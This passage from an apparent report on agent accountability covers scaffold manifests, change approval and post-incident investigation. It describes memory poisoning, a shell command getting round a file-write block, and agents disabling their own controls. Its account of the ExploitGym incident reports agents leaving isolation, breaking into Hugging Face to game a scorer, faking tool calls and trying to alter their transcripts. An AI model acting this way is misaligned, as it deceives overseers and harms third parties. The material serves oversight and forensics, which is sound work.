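4. It stores the list and writes the manifest hash into every log entry from that run.

Suppose Monday's edit moved the refund agent from version 7 to version 8. The table compares two runs that started with the same memory. Its four-character hashes are invented.

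| Part | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3f0a | 3f0a |
| Rules | 91c2 | 91c2 |
| Refund skill | 5be7 (limit 50 euros) | d208 (limit 500 euros) |
| Delivery skill | c64e | c64e |
| Memory at the start | 77e1 | 77e1 |
| Model | Model A, March release | Model A, March release |
| Harness | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Refund tool | e19b | e19b |
| **Manifest hash** | **40bd** | **f5a6** |

If the log entry for a refund contains f5a6, the investigator looks up the list with that hash and compares it with the list for 40bd. Only the refund skill differs. The investigator then opens both texts of that skill in the version history, which should also name who approved version 8. This requires the shop to keep every version of every file as well as the hashes.

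Published designs differ in what they hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the hashes of the agent program, tools and loaded skills directly into each event. This takes more space, but an investigator can identify the parts even if the list of them is lost. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) computes one hash over a session's software components, settings, user script and output. Including the output ties a result to what produced it, but two runs of the same version get different hashes if their outputs differ.

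*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) adds to the list whether each skill was only installed, visible to the model, activated or excluded. Tank and Nama's results suggest that the list should include even unopened skills.

The manifest must record what the model received, which may differ from the files on disk. In Hermes, an edit to SOUL.md during a session takes effect only in the next one, so the current file may be newer than the version in use. OpenClaw by default shortens startup files longer than 20,000 characters, so a rule near the end of a long file may never reach the model. The harness should therefore hash the text it inserts as well as the file. In moo-agent, learned rules apply immediately, which requires a new manifest mid-run.

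A Git version number alone would also leave some changes unrecorded. OpenClaw keeps its configuration and centrally managed skills outside the folder it recommends backing up. External tools can change after someone has vetted them, which Gertler and colleagues call a "rug-pull" attack. The harness needs its own entry in the list because it also affects what the agent does.

### Rolling back one part

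If the shop decides the 500-euro limit was a mistake, it can restore the old refund skill without changing anything else. With a single long prompt, restoring Monday morning's copy would also discard any corrections made since. The shop should save the restored text as version 9 so that version 8 stays in the history. The refund skill's hash would be 5be7 again, confirming that the file matches the one in version 7.

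Restoring the skill does not undo what the agent wrote elsewhere. If the agent saved a note on Thursday saying that refunds up to 500 euros need no approval, the note remains after the rollback and may influence later runs. The shop should check memories written while version 8 was in use, and restore an earlier copy of memory if it cannot tell which ones are safe.

### How much edits change behaviour

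Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions per agent. One agent used the default settings. Four had different SOUL.md files, four had different models and four had different AGENTS.md files.

| What varied | Mean words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
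| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| SOUL.md | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

The identity file had the largest effect on style, which is unsurprising because the files specified particular styles. The agent that averaged nine words had instructions to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph. There was only one agent per setting, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The instruction that started each session also varied between the groups, so comparisons within a group are more reliable than comparisons with the default agent. None of the measures concerned consequential actions. The skill-file experiment by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence about those.

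Instructions can also be present and have little visible effect. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave each of three models sixteen invented identities, each of which included the name of a predecessor. The agents gave that name in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but in only one when asked to describe who they were and where they came from. In a follow-up with eight identities, naming the details in the question raised the number of answers with all three identifying details from none to seven. A manifest therefore shows which text the model received, but an investigator needs other evidence to decide whether that text affected a particular action.

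In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) tested whether software could recognise risky edits from their wording. They took 63 public skills and wrote altered versions that made the agent more or less likely to seek sensitive data, giving 68 pairs. Their program converted each version into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then learned which direction of change corresponded to data-seeking. It correctly classified 91% of pairs left out of its training. A keyword filter classified 63% correctly, and GPT-5.4 classified all 68 correctly.

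The edits were deliberately clear, and nobody ran the altered skills, so the study supports screening edits before approval but doesn't measure their effect on behaviour. In a trial on a working Hermes agent, the program gave its largest score to an edit that added remote access and the ability to set up virtual machines. That edit is worth showing to a person, even if it turns out to be harmless.

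An agent's instructions can look harmless and still precede serious trouble. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* describes an agent that published a hostile post about a developer named Shambaugh. The operator later released the agent's SOUL.md, and Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary it looked. The article attributes the agent's aggression to this file, but nobody has tested that by running the same agent without it. The operator had also given the agent loose instructions such as "Respond how you want."

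### When a skill contradicts a rule

The harness combines the shop's separate files into text for one model. Suppose AGENTS.md requires a supervisor's consent for refunds above 100 euros, but the new refund skill requires immediate payment of any refund up to 500 euros. The model may follow the skill even though the rule is in AGENTS.md. The harness may also load a different skill than the shop expects. In OpenClaw, for example, a skill in the agent's own folder replaces a centrally managed skill with the same name.

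The best answer is to enforce important limits outside the model. Gertler and colleagues distinguish instructions, which the model may fail to follow, from controls that apply whatever the model outputs. If the payment tool rejects any refund above 100 euros without a supervisor's consent, the contradictory skill can cause failed requests but not unauthorised payments. AGENTS.md can still state the limit so that the agent avoids making requests the tool will reject.

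A rule such as "be patient with upset customers" is too vague for a payment tool to enforce. The shop has to test rules like this in the complete scaffold, including cases where a skill conflicts with a rule, because reviewing each file alone would miss such conflicts.

### Memory that nobody has approved

Memory is the weakest part of the arrangement, because an agent may write to it in every conversation. A manager who had to approve each note would either delay the agent or approve notes without reading them. But an unreviewed note can act like a rule. A customer could tell the shop's agent that a manager had authorised larger refunds, and the agent might save the claim as a fact. Leshin and colleagues cite a March 2026 demonstration in which Cisco researchers inserted malicious instructions into Claude Code's memory file and changed its behaviour across later sessions and projects.

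The shop can let the agent write freely to memory while limiting what memory can do. As with skills, a false note about refunds is much less dangerous if the payment tool enforces the refund limit. The harness can also restrict where memory applies. OpenClaw's instructions reserve MEMORY.md for private sessions with the owner, mainly to avoid exposing personal information to others. If a note should become a general rule, the agent can propose it as an edit to AGENTS.md or a skill for a person to review.

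For accountability, the log should record each memory write with the conversation that led to it, and each run should include a hash of memory at the start. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes this hash optional in its proposed manifest. Without it, two runs would have the same manifest hash even if only one began with the false note about refunds. If the memory hash is included, the manifest hash may change daily while the agent remains at version 8, so the shop should also keep a separate hash of the approved parts. When the agent looks up an older note during a run, the log should include the retrieved text, because the starting hash does not show which notes the model read.

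### A model that changes under the same files

A shop that rents a hosted model can't hash its weights, so it has to rely on the provider's name for the model. The provider could change the model without changing the name, and the shop's manifests would still match even though the agent behaved differently. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, agents with identical files but different models ranged from 96 to 216 words per message, and two of the four stayed in a single community. Because those were different models, the result doesn't show how much an unannounced update to one model would matter.

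If the provider offers a dated model version, the shop should request it and log the model identifier returned with each response. The survey's proposed manifest also has a field for a hash of the weights or a certificate attesting to them. A provider could use a certificate to vouch for its model without releasing the weights, but the shop would still have to trust the provider to be honest.

The shop can check for unannounced changes by sending the agent the same test requests at regular intervals. Zhao and Zhao propose a similar comparison for an agent that moves to a new model, keeping its identity and the questions the same. The scoring method must also stay the same, because when they had two models grade identical answers, Claude Opus 5 gave a mean score 12.5 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra's. For refunds, the shop can avoid this problem by checking the amount in the tool call.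 If the results change but the manifest does not, the shop has reason to suspect the model, though it will know only that the change happened between the last two tests.

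## How does a person approve a change, and how good is the check?

The version history records who approved version 8 of the refund agent. That record means little unless the approver saw the 500-euro limit and agreed to it, and unless version 8 could be deployed only with their approval.

### From proposal to live version

A thorough approval procedure has six steps:

1. A person or the agent proposes a new text for one scaffold file and gives a reason.
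2. The system saves the proposal in a pending area that the harness never loads.
3. A program checks the file's format and runs any tests.
4. The reviewer sees a diff, a display of the lines that the proposal removes and adds.
5. The reviewer accepts or refuses, and the system logs the decision with the reviewer's name, the time and the hash of the exact text.
6. At the start of the next session, the harness checks that an accepted text still has the hash in the log entry, then loads it.

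The log should also record refusals. If one manager refuses a 500-euro limit in the morning and a colleague accepts the same text in the afternoon, a log of only approvals would not show that they disagreed.

Suppose a support employee proposed Monday's edit under the title "Clearer refund wording". The reviewer sees this diff, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

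```
  Refunds for damaged goods
- Say sorry and ask for a photo of the damage.
+ Apologise, thank the customer for waiting and ask for a photo.
- Check the order number and pay refunds up to 50 euros at once.
+ Check that the order is the customer's own and pay refunds up to 500 euros at once.
```

Almost everything in the diff fits its title. The exception is the refund limit, which rises from 50 to 500 euros in a line that also adds a sensible check on the order. A reviewer reading for tone could easily miss the extra zero and accept the change. The format check in step 3 would not catch it, because 500 is also a valid number. The log would then contain a real approval of a limit the reviewer never noticed. An investigator could fairly hold the reviewer responsible for accepting the text, but could not conclude that the reviewer had decided to allow 480-euro refunds.

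### What exactly the reviewer approved

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not record which content she approved or which policy was in force at the time. The paper's design covers approval of actions that are hard to undo, such as merging an agent's code into the protected copy of a project. Putting a new refund skill into the live scaffold is also a merge, so the design applies to change approval with little adjustment.

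In this design, only one program holds the credential needed to merge. Before merging, it finds the approval record and compares the hash there with the hash of the content to be merged. If the content has changed since the approval, the program does not merge it. The program also checks that the workflow passed through the required approval step and that the reviewer decided under the policy version the system fixed at the start.

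A reviewer can also correct a proposal before accepting it. Suppose the manager notices the new limit, changes 500 to 100 and accepts the rest. The record then contains separate hashes for the proposed text, the manager's edit and the result. Only the result can go live, and an investigator can later tell the employee's words from the manager's.

The hash identifies the text, but the manager's responsibility also depends on what the screen displayed. If the review page cut off long lines, the manager might not have seen the figure 500. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore store the decision together with the diff, the test results, any other documents the reviewer received, and the version of the program that displayed them. Test reports and policy pages change, so without this record an investigator who opened them a month later might see something different from what the reviewer saw.

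Stored evidence also helps people reuse old decisions. If the manager has already approved an identical change, the system can skip a second review after checking that the relevant evidence and the policy are the same. It then writes a new record that points to the earlier one.

The snapshot cannot include anything the reviewer learned elsewhere, such as a colleague's explanation, and it doesn't prove that the reviewer read what was on the screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the record format on 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the old data included the content, the rebuilt records reproduced its hash. This is good evidence that the format can hold real decisions, but the researchers did not test it in a live approval system.

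*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes checking an agent's run by matching every change that occurred against the approved changes in the log. The check compares only the type of operation and its target. Metere acknowledges that if a person approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line to the same file, the check still passes.

### Why a loaded skill stays fixed

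Step 6 delays an approved edit until the next session. Metere makes this a strict rule. Once the harness has loaded a skill, the agent cannot edit it, add to its signed description or raise its trust level until the session ends.

If the agent tries to change the file anyway, the harness treats the attempt as an irreversible action and asks a person to approve or deny it. The log records the decision and the file's hash before and after the proposed change. An approved change produces a new skill, which someone must verify again before the next session.

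Without this rule, an agent could load a skill that a reviewer had verified, rewrite it and continue under the old verification. The rule also simplifies investigations, because each session has only one version of each skill. A customer chat that began before Monday's approval would keep the 50-euro limit until it ended, and one that began afterwards would have the 500-euro limit.

The drawback is that corrections also have to wait. If the shop discovered the mistake on Thursday, it would have to restore the old text and end any running sessions. A related problem, which Metere lists as open, is how to remove a skill from a running session after the operator stops trusting the person who signed it.

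Metere's version numbers can only go up. The harness rejects an older signed copy once it has seen a newer one, so nobody can bring back a withdrawn version by supplying its old signature. This is another reason for the shop to save its restored refund skill as version 9 and have someone sign it again.

Metere drew these rules from an open-source framework made by Enclawed, Metere's employer. The paper reports 27,000 simulated runs in which the comparison between log and files never raised a false alarm or missed a planted fault. The runs tested only this comparison, not how well frozen skills work in practice.

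### Tests of two approval systems

*Harnessing Agent Skills* reports tests of two working harnesses, Hermes and LangChain's open-source Deep Agents. The testers scripted the proposals and the reviewer's answers, so the results are about the software, not anyone's judgement.

In Hermes, the operator can require approval for skill edits. With that setting on, a proposed edit went into a pending store, and the current skill did not change while the edit was pending or if the testers refused it. Hermes applied the exact text of a valid edit when the testers approved it, but when they approved a malformed edit, a format check rejected it and the old version stayed in place. A log should therefore record approval and activation as separate events, because an approved edit may not take effect.

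The testers also found a fault in the preview shown to reviewers. When an edit replaced a whole file, the preview failed in the same way whether the new text was valid or malformed. The preview program treated the edit as a search-and-replace with nothing to search for, while the program that carried out approvals correctly treated it as a full replacement. A reviewer could therefore approve a text without seeing it, and Hermes would apply it. From a stored copy of the failed preview, an investigator could tell that the reviewer had not seen the text before approving it.

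Hermes kept the hashes of the skill before and after each change, but its record did not link them to the proposal or the approval, so the testers had to make that connection themselves. An investigator could tell from this record that version 7 had become version 8, but not which decision had allowed it. Later releases may differ from the version the testers examined.

In the Deep Agents test, the testers tried to protect a file with a rule that denied writing to its folder. The rule blocked an edit made with the agent's file tool, but the agent could also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and one of these commands overwrote the file. LangChain's documentation says that the rule covers only the built-in file tools. The testers then required a person's approval for every shell command. Refusing the harmful command protected the file, and approving a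 harmless one let the agent finish its report.

Protecting one way of changing the scaffold leaves the others open. If the shop's agent must submit skill edits through an approval page but can also run shell commands, it may be able to overwrite the refund skill directly. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar weakness in coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, which can usually access the user's own credentials when they run commands. The most reliable fix is to run the agent under an account that cannot write to the live scaffold and have a separate program install approved versions.

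Reviewers also need to know how a particular harness interprets a file, because the same one-line addition to a skill could be harmless in one harness and remove a layer of action approval in another. For example, a skill can list the tools it expects to use in a field called "allowed-tools". In Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, this field can approve those tools in advance, so that the harness no longer asks the user. GitHub's example is an image-conversion skill that can approve the shell in advance to run one script, but that approval covers far more than the script. In the Deep Agents test, the field had no effect on permissions.

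*Harnessing Agent Skills* notes that OpenClaw's Skill Workshop does not require a review before the agent uses a new skill version, though it checks new versions as it saves them, keeps their history and lets users undo them.

### The change to Grok's prompt

xAI already had a review process when someone changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025, as described earlier. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes users who asked about a streaming service's name changes or a baseball player's salary and received remarks about South Africa. xAI said that it had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

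The statement did not name anyone or explain how the change had avoided review. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's replies are not evidence of who edited its instructions.

xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to respond to problems with Grok's answers around the clock.

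Fortune (2025) reported a similar incident three months earlier, in February, when users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it after they complained. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompt. In a post quoted in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he also wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. The visible prompt helped outsiders find the instruction only after it had gone live, whereas change approval is supposed to stop such an instruction before then.

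Events in July tested the promise to publish. Users complained about an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Grok then began posting antisemitic replies, which xAI traced to an update to an "upstream code path" on the night of 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company removed the old code responsible and said it was publishing the new prompt.

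xAI's explanation quoted prompt text telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended a system that would publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

xAI did continue to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the reply bot on X among those available. But the July episode shows that the public history could omit instructions that affected the bot. A company can avoid this by generating its record from the text that the harness actually sends to the model, as a manifest should. It should also review changes to the code that assembles the prompt, because reviewing the prompt files alone would miss a fault like July's.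 The other two promises concern xAI's internal practice, which outsiders cannot check from a list of published prompts.

### How reviewers cope with more changes

A procedure that nobody can bypass still depends on the reviewer's attention. The best measurements come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes per engineer using AI.

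| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled. These approvals rose from just over half of human-reviewed changes to roughly seven in ten.

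These figures suggest that reviewers paid less attention to each change, but they do not show that more bad changes got through. A reviewer may read a change closely and leave no comment. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and that a rising number of changes can dilute the share of reversals.

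The study applies to agent scaffolds only by analogy. A program with a serious error often crashes or fails its tests, which helps code reviewers notice the error, but reviewers of a skill may not have that help. Version 8 of the refund skill would run smoothly and pay out too much, and the shop might not reverse it until someone examined the accounts. The number of changes could be a problem for skills too, since AI agents and bots already write many of the revisions to public skills and can propose edits much faster than a manager can read them.

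### Does sign-off become a formality?

Critics of human approval argue that a busy person will eventually accept everything. Metere claims that operators who must consent to every irreversible action start to "rubber-stamp every prompt". Metere offers no measurements, but the increase in silent approvals that He and colleagues found is consistent with the claim.

Metere proposes asking people for approval less often. Each skill has one of four trust levels, which determine when the harness must stop and ask.

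| Level | What someone has done | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed powers | When the action falls outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents that try to cause damage | When the action falls outside the list |
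| Formal | A program has proved that the skill stays within its list | When the action falls outside the list |

Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. The scheme would mean fewer prompts, but it makes each change approval more important. If the shop had given version 8 the declared level and listed refunds among its powers, the harness would have approved Thursday's 480-euro payment automatically. The reviewer who missed the extra zero on Monday would have been the last person able to stop it. The tested level would not help much either, because its trials check that every change to a set of files matches an approved entry in the log, not whether 500 euros is a sensible limit.

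The shop could also sort proposed edits by risk and save its reviewers' time for the serious ones. In their work on past decisions, Bindschaedler and colleagues combined the reuse of earlier decisions about code with a rule that skipped review for documentation-only changes. Together these avoided 8.5% of code reviews, and the automatic decision differed from the human one in about 1% of the skipped cases.

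For translations, a rule skipped review of short, low-risk passages that passed checks on terminology and structure. The outcome differed from the translator's recorded decision for roughly 63% of the skipped passages. A keyword search identified some of the reasons, including clumsy phrasing and word order that the automatic checks did not cover. A rule that departs from human decisions this often is a poor substitute for review, although the disagreement doesn't prove that the translator was right. This evidence again concerns action approval and ordinary code, not an agent's instructions.

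A shop that let "wording changes" skip review would make the same mistake, because Monday's edit had that title. A program should assign the risk level based on the edit's content. It could require a person to review any edit that changes a number, a tool, a permission or an approval rule, whatever the proposer called it.

Smaller diffs would make the remaining reviews easier. If the employee had to propose the new limit separately from the new wording, the reviewer would see one line in which 50 became 500. But small edits can add up to a large change that nobody would have accepted at once, as in Gertler and colleagues' example of an agent that gradually disables its own controls. The reviewer should therefore also periodically see how the current file differs from the last version that someone read in full.

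Behavioural tests can show a reviewer what an edit does. Before anyone approves version 8, the shop could run versions 7 and 8 on the same invented requests, using a payment tool that moves no money. The reviewer would then see that version 7 referred a 480-euro request to a supervisor and version 8 paid it, which is much harder to overlook than a zero in the edit. The shop would have to run each request several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. It would also have to include tasks unrelated to refunds, because Tank and Nama found that skills can cause failures elsewhere.

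Of the eight systems compared in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, only Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had a documented way to test a skill against criteria written for it, and both treat such testing as optional. Tests also cover only the situations someone thought to include, so an edit that changed the limit for a single customer could pass all of them.

A second reviewer protects most against one person acting alone, as the xAI employee did in February 2025. It is less useful against a missed digit, because two people who read the same diff under the same misleading title may make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other to be thorough. It also adds work for reviewers who may already have too much. An AI reviewer takes less of their time and could point out the changed number. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review replaced part of the human review instead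 of adding to it.

The second signature is more useful if it comes from someone with a different responsibility. Metere's harness rejects a skill if its signer isn't authorized to vouch for the skill's stated trust level. If the shop moved its refund limit into a separate file, as suggested earlier, the harness could likewise reject any new version of that file that the finance manager had not signed.

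## How do investigators use the records after an incident?

On Friday, a manager at the shop notices the 480-euro refund and asks who is responsible for it. The investigator starts with the action log and works back to the people who proposed and approved the refund skill.

### Tracing the 480-euro refund

1. **Find the entry.** The investigator searches the refund tool's entries for 480. The correlation identifier leads to the customer's message and to the payment provider's confirmation, which should show the same amount and recipient.
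2. **Verify the chain.** Recalculating the hashes on a copy of the log gives 237 after the third refund. The accountant received the same value on Thursday evening, so nobody has changed the three entries since then.
3. **Read the manifest hash.** The entry contains f5a6.
4. **Match it to a version.** The stored list for f5a6 belongs to version 8. It differs from version 7 only in the refund skill, whose hash is d208 instead of 5be7.
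5. **Open the diff.** The limit rose from 50 to 500 euros.
6. **Open the approval.** It names the employee who proposed the edit and the reviewer who accepted it. It also contains the hash d208, so the reviewer accepted exactly the text that the agent loaded. The stored copy of the review page shows the title "Clearer refund wording" and whether the new figure was visible.

If the second step had failed, a forger could have replaced the manifest hash along with the amount. The investigator would then have to rely on backups and the payment provider's records.

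Investigators can also use the manifest hash to measure the damage. Searching runs marked f5a6 for refunds above 50 euros shows how much the shop has overpaid since Monday, including in cases nobody has complained about.

In this case, the agent stayed within a limit that the shop had approved. The reviewer has to answer for accepting the text, and the employee has to answer for giving it a misleading title. Whoever designed the procedure has to explain why one person could approve a tenfold increase. The records don't show whether the employee raised the limit deliberately, so the investigator still has to ask. They also don't prove that the edit caused the payment, because the agent might have ignored the old limit and paid anyway.

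### When the hash matches no approved version

Suppose instead that the entry contains the manifest hash 7c1e, which matches no approved version. The mismatch could be innocent, because a new memory note or a vendor's update also changes the manifest hash. The investigator compares the stored list for 7c1e with the list for version 7. If the list for 7c1e gives the refund skill the hash a91d, and no approval record contains that hash, the agent probably used a text of that skill that nobody had approved.

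The log can show roughly when the text changed. If the last run with the approved skill began at 14:05 on Monday and the first run with the unknown skill began at 14:20, the investigator can concentrate on those fifteen minutes. The server's login records show who had access, and the action log may show the agent running a command that wrote to the skill folder.

Nobody can turn a hash back into text, so if the shop kept no copy of the altered skill, the investigator can only guess at the text and check its hash. For example, the investigator could replace 50 with 500 in version 7 and check whether the result has the hash a91d. Even if 500 is the correct limit, the hashes won't match if the two texts differ elsewhere by a single space.

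In this case, no reviewer consented to the new limit, so responsibility shifts to whoever changed the file and whoever let the harness load it without checking its hash. If an employee bypassed review, the case resembles the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt. If the agent changed its own skill, the investigator has to find out who gave it permission to edit that skill. The approval system may also have lost the record of an approval, so the investigator should check its backups and error messages before accusing anyone.

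### What an investigation has to answer

The refund involves one agent and one payment, so it needs only a short investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses seven questions that are also useful for testing the shop's two kinds of record.

| Question | Action log | Manifest and version history | What else an investigator needs |
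|---|---|---|---|
| Which models acted, and in what setting? | Manifest hash for each run | Model name, harness and settings | Confirmation from the provider of a hosted model |
| What instructions did they have? | Messages from users and other agents | Identity, rules and skills in force | Instructions that arrived by an unlogged route |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Tool calls, results and times | Nothing | Records from the affected systems |
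| What was their reasoning? | Written reasoning, if the log includes it | Nothing | Evidence that the written reasoning is accurate |
| Did they conceal anything? | Attempts through logged tools | Edits that weakened a control | A record outside the agents' reach |
| Did they work together? | Logged messages between agents | Nothing | Traffic through channels nobody meant them to use |
| Did the task encourage the behaviour? | Failed attempts and retries | Task instructions stored in the scaffold | Knowledge of whether the task was possible |

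METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also wants independent investigators to examine root causes, according to The Decoder. They would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Investigators can't answer those questions from an action log or a scaffold history, so they need access to the developer's training records and staff.

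An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine suggests a test that an organisation can run before anything goes wrong. The organisation picks one consequential action that an agent took last week and tries to explain it using only existing records. The records should show who the agent was, what it could do, why the system allowed the action and what information influenced the action. The shop could run this test on any refund.

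### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI required a much larger investigation. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Agents that should have worked in isolation began communicating through an internal store of software packages. Many then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

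Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had two main sources. One was a copy of the store that the agents had used as a message board. It held about 1.2 million relevant entries, mostly fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

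At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a sample of messages back to their senders, they found that most of the senders were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had.

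METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, including those that only did supporting work, such as looking for exposed passwords. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

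The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given such tasks had worked out how to generate the correct answer, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not read transcripts.

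OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, puts more emphasis on the agents' belief that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. The agents could have had both motives, but METR's account has more direct support because it draws on their reasoning and messages. If the log had left out written reasoning, as Agent Flight Recorder's does, the team could still have studied the messages but would have known much less about why individual agents joined.

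Investigators would also have learned little from a manifest in this case. The original instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness in their target, but other agents later gave them new assignments through the board. Two agents could have started with identical scaffolds and behaved differently because only one had found the board.

Several questions remained open:

- **Why the agents stopped.** Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators suspected an outside process but could not identify it.
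- **Whether the transcripts were accurate.** At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked to test ways of fooling the scorer. The fakes that the team found were small and obvious, but better ones might have escaped notice.
- **Whether anyone had altered the board.** Agents had gained administrator access by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The team found no successful edits but could not rule them out. Regular outside checkpoints would have settled this for the entries they covered.

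OpenAI chose the investigation's dates and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Reading a log that is too large to read

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The team instead combined searches, random samples and review by AI models, each of which can miss different things.

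A search is fast and repeatable, but it finds only what someone thought to look for. OpenAI first searched for known signs of the intrusion and missed most of the relevant agents. The later search for the board's name worked better because every agent that used the board left that name in its transcript. The shop's search for f5a6 has the same advantage because the harness writes the manifest hash into every entry.

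A random sample can show how much a search missed. The team drew 100 messages and had an AI model look for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for all but one of the rest. The investigators estimated that their agents had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although with a sample of 100 the true share could plausibly be as low as about 95%. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity.

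Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. If the shop had made 1,000 refunds and one was wrong, a random sample of 100 would miss it nine times out of ten.

To find particular behaviours, the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read every transcript twelve times, with a different question each time. One question was about participation in the attack and another was about attempts to deceive people. The model listed relevant steps, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and the human investigators checked selected passages. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

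The team's checks give some idea of how accurate these methods were:

| Task | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Find the authors of 15 messages about the attack in the first set of transcripts | First search found 3; a more detailed search found 6 | A failed search does not show that a record is missing |
| Find agents interested in altering their transcripts | At least 20% under a strict definition; about 50% under looser ones | The question can change the answer as much as the evidence does |
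| Find transcripts with faked tool calls | 96 found, but several known cases missed | The count is a minimum |
| Estimate the times of individual actions | Median error about 12 seconds; 99.8% within five minutes; worst error about nine hours | Most of the timeline is reliable, but some parts are not |

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They then tested the method on about 139,000 known times. Those times tended to be close together, so the errors were probably larger elsewhere. A time field in every entry would have made the estimates unnecessary.

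These checks do not give an overall error rate. The investigators also caught AI agents overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying and described malicious acts too charitably. Some of the attacking agents had used the same model, so the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception, though they found no specific evidence of it.

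Researchers are also developing tools to locate the step where a run went wrong. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies, including 16 methods for diagnosing failures. Some repeatedly narrow down the suspect steps, while others train a model on past failures or change a step and run the agent again. One method tries to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on.

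All 16 diagnostic methods work only after the run has finished. Four of the nine methods the survey lists for detecting abnormal behaviour can report a result while the agent is still working. An operator who wants to stop a suspicious payment therefore needs a detector that works during the run, and can diagnose the problem afterwards.

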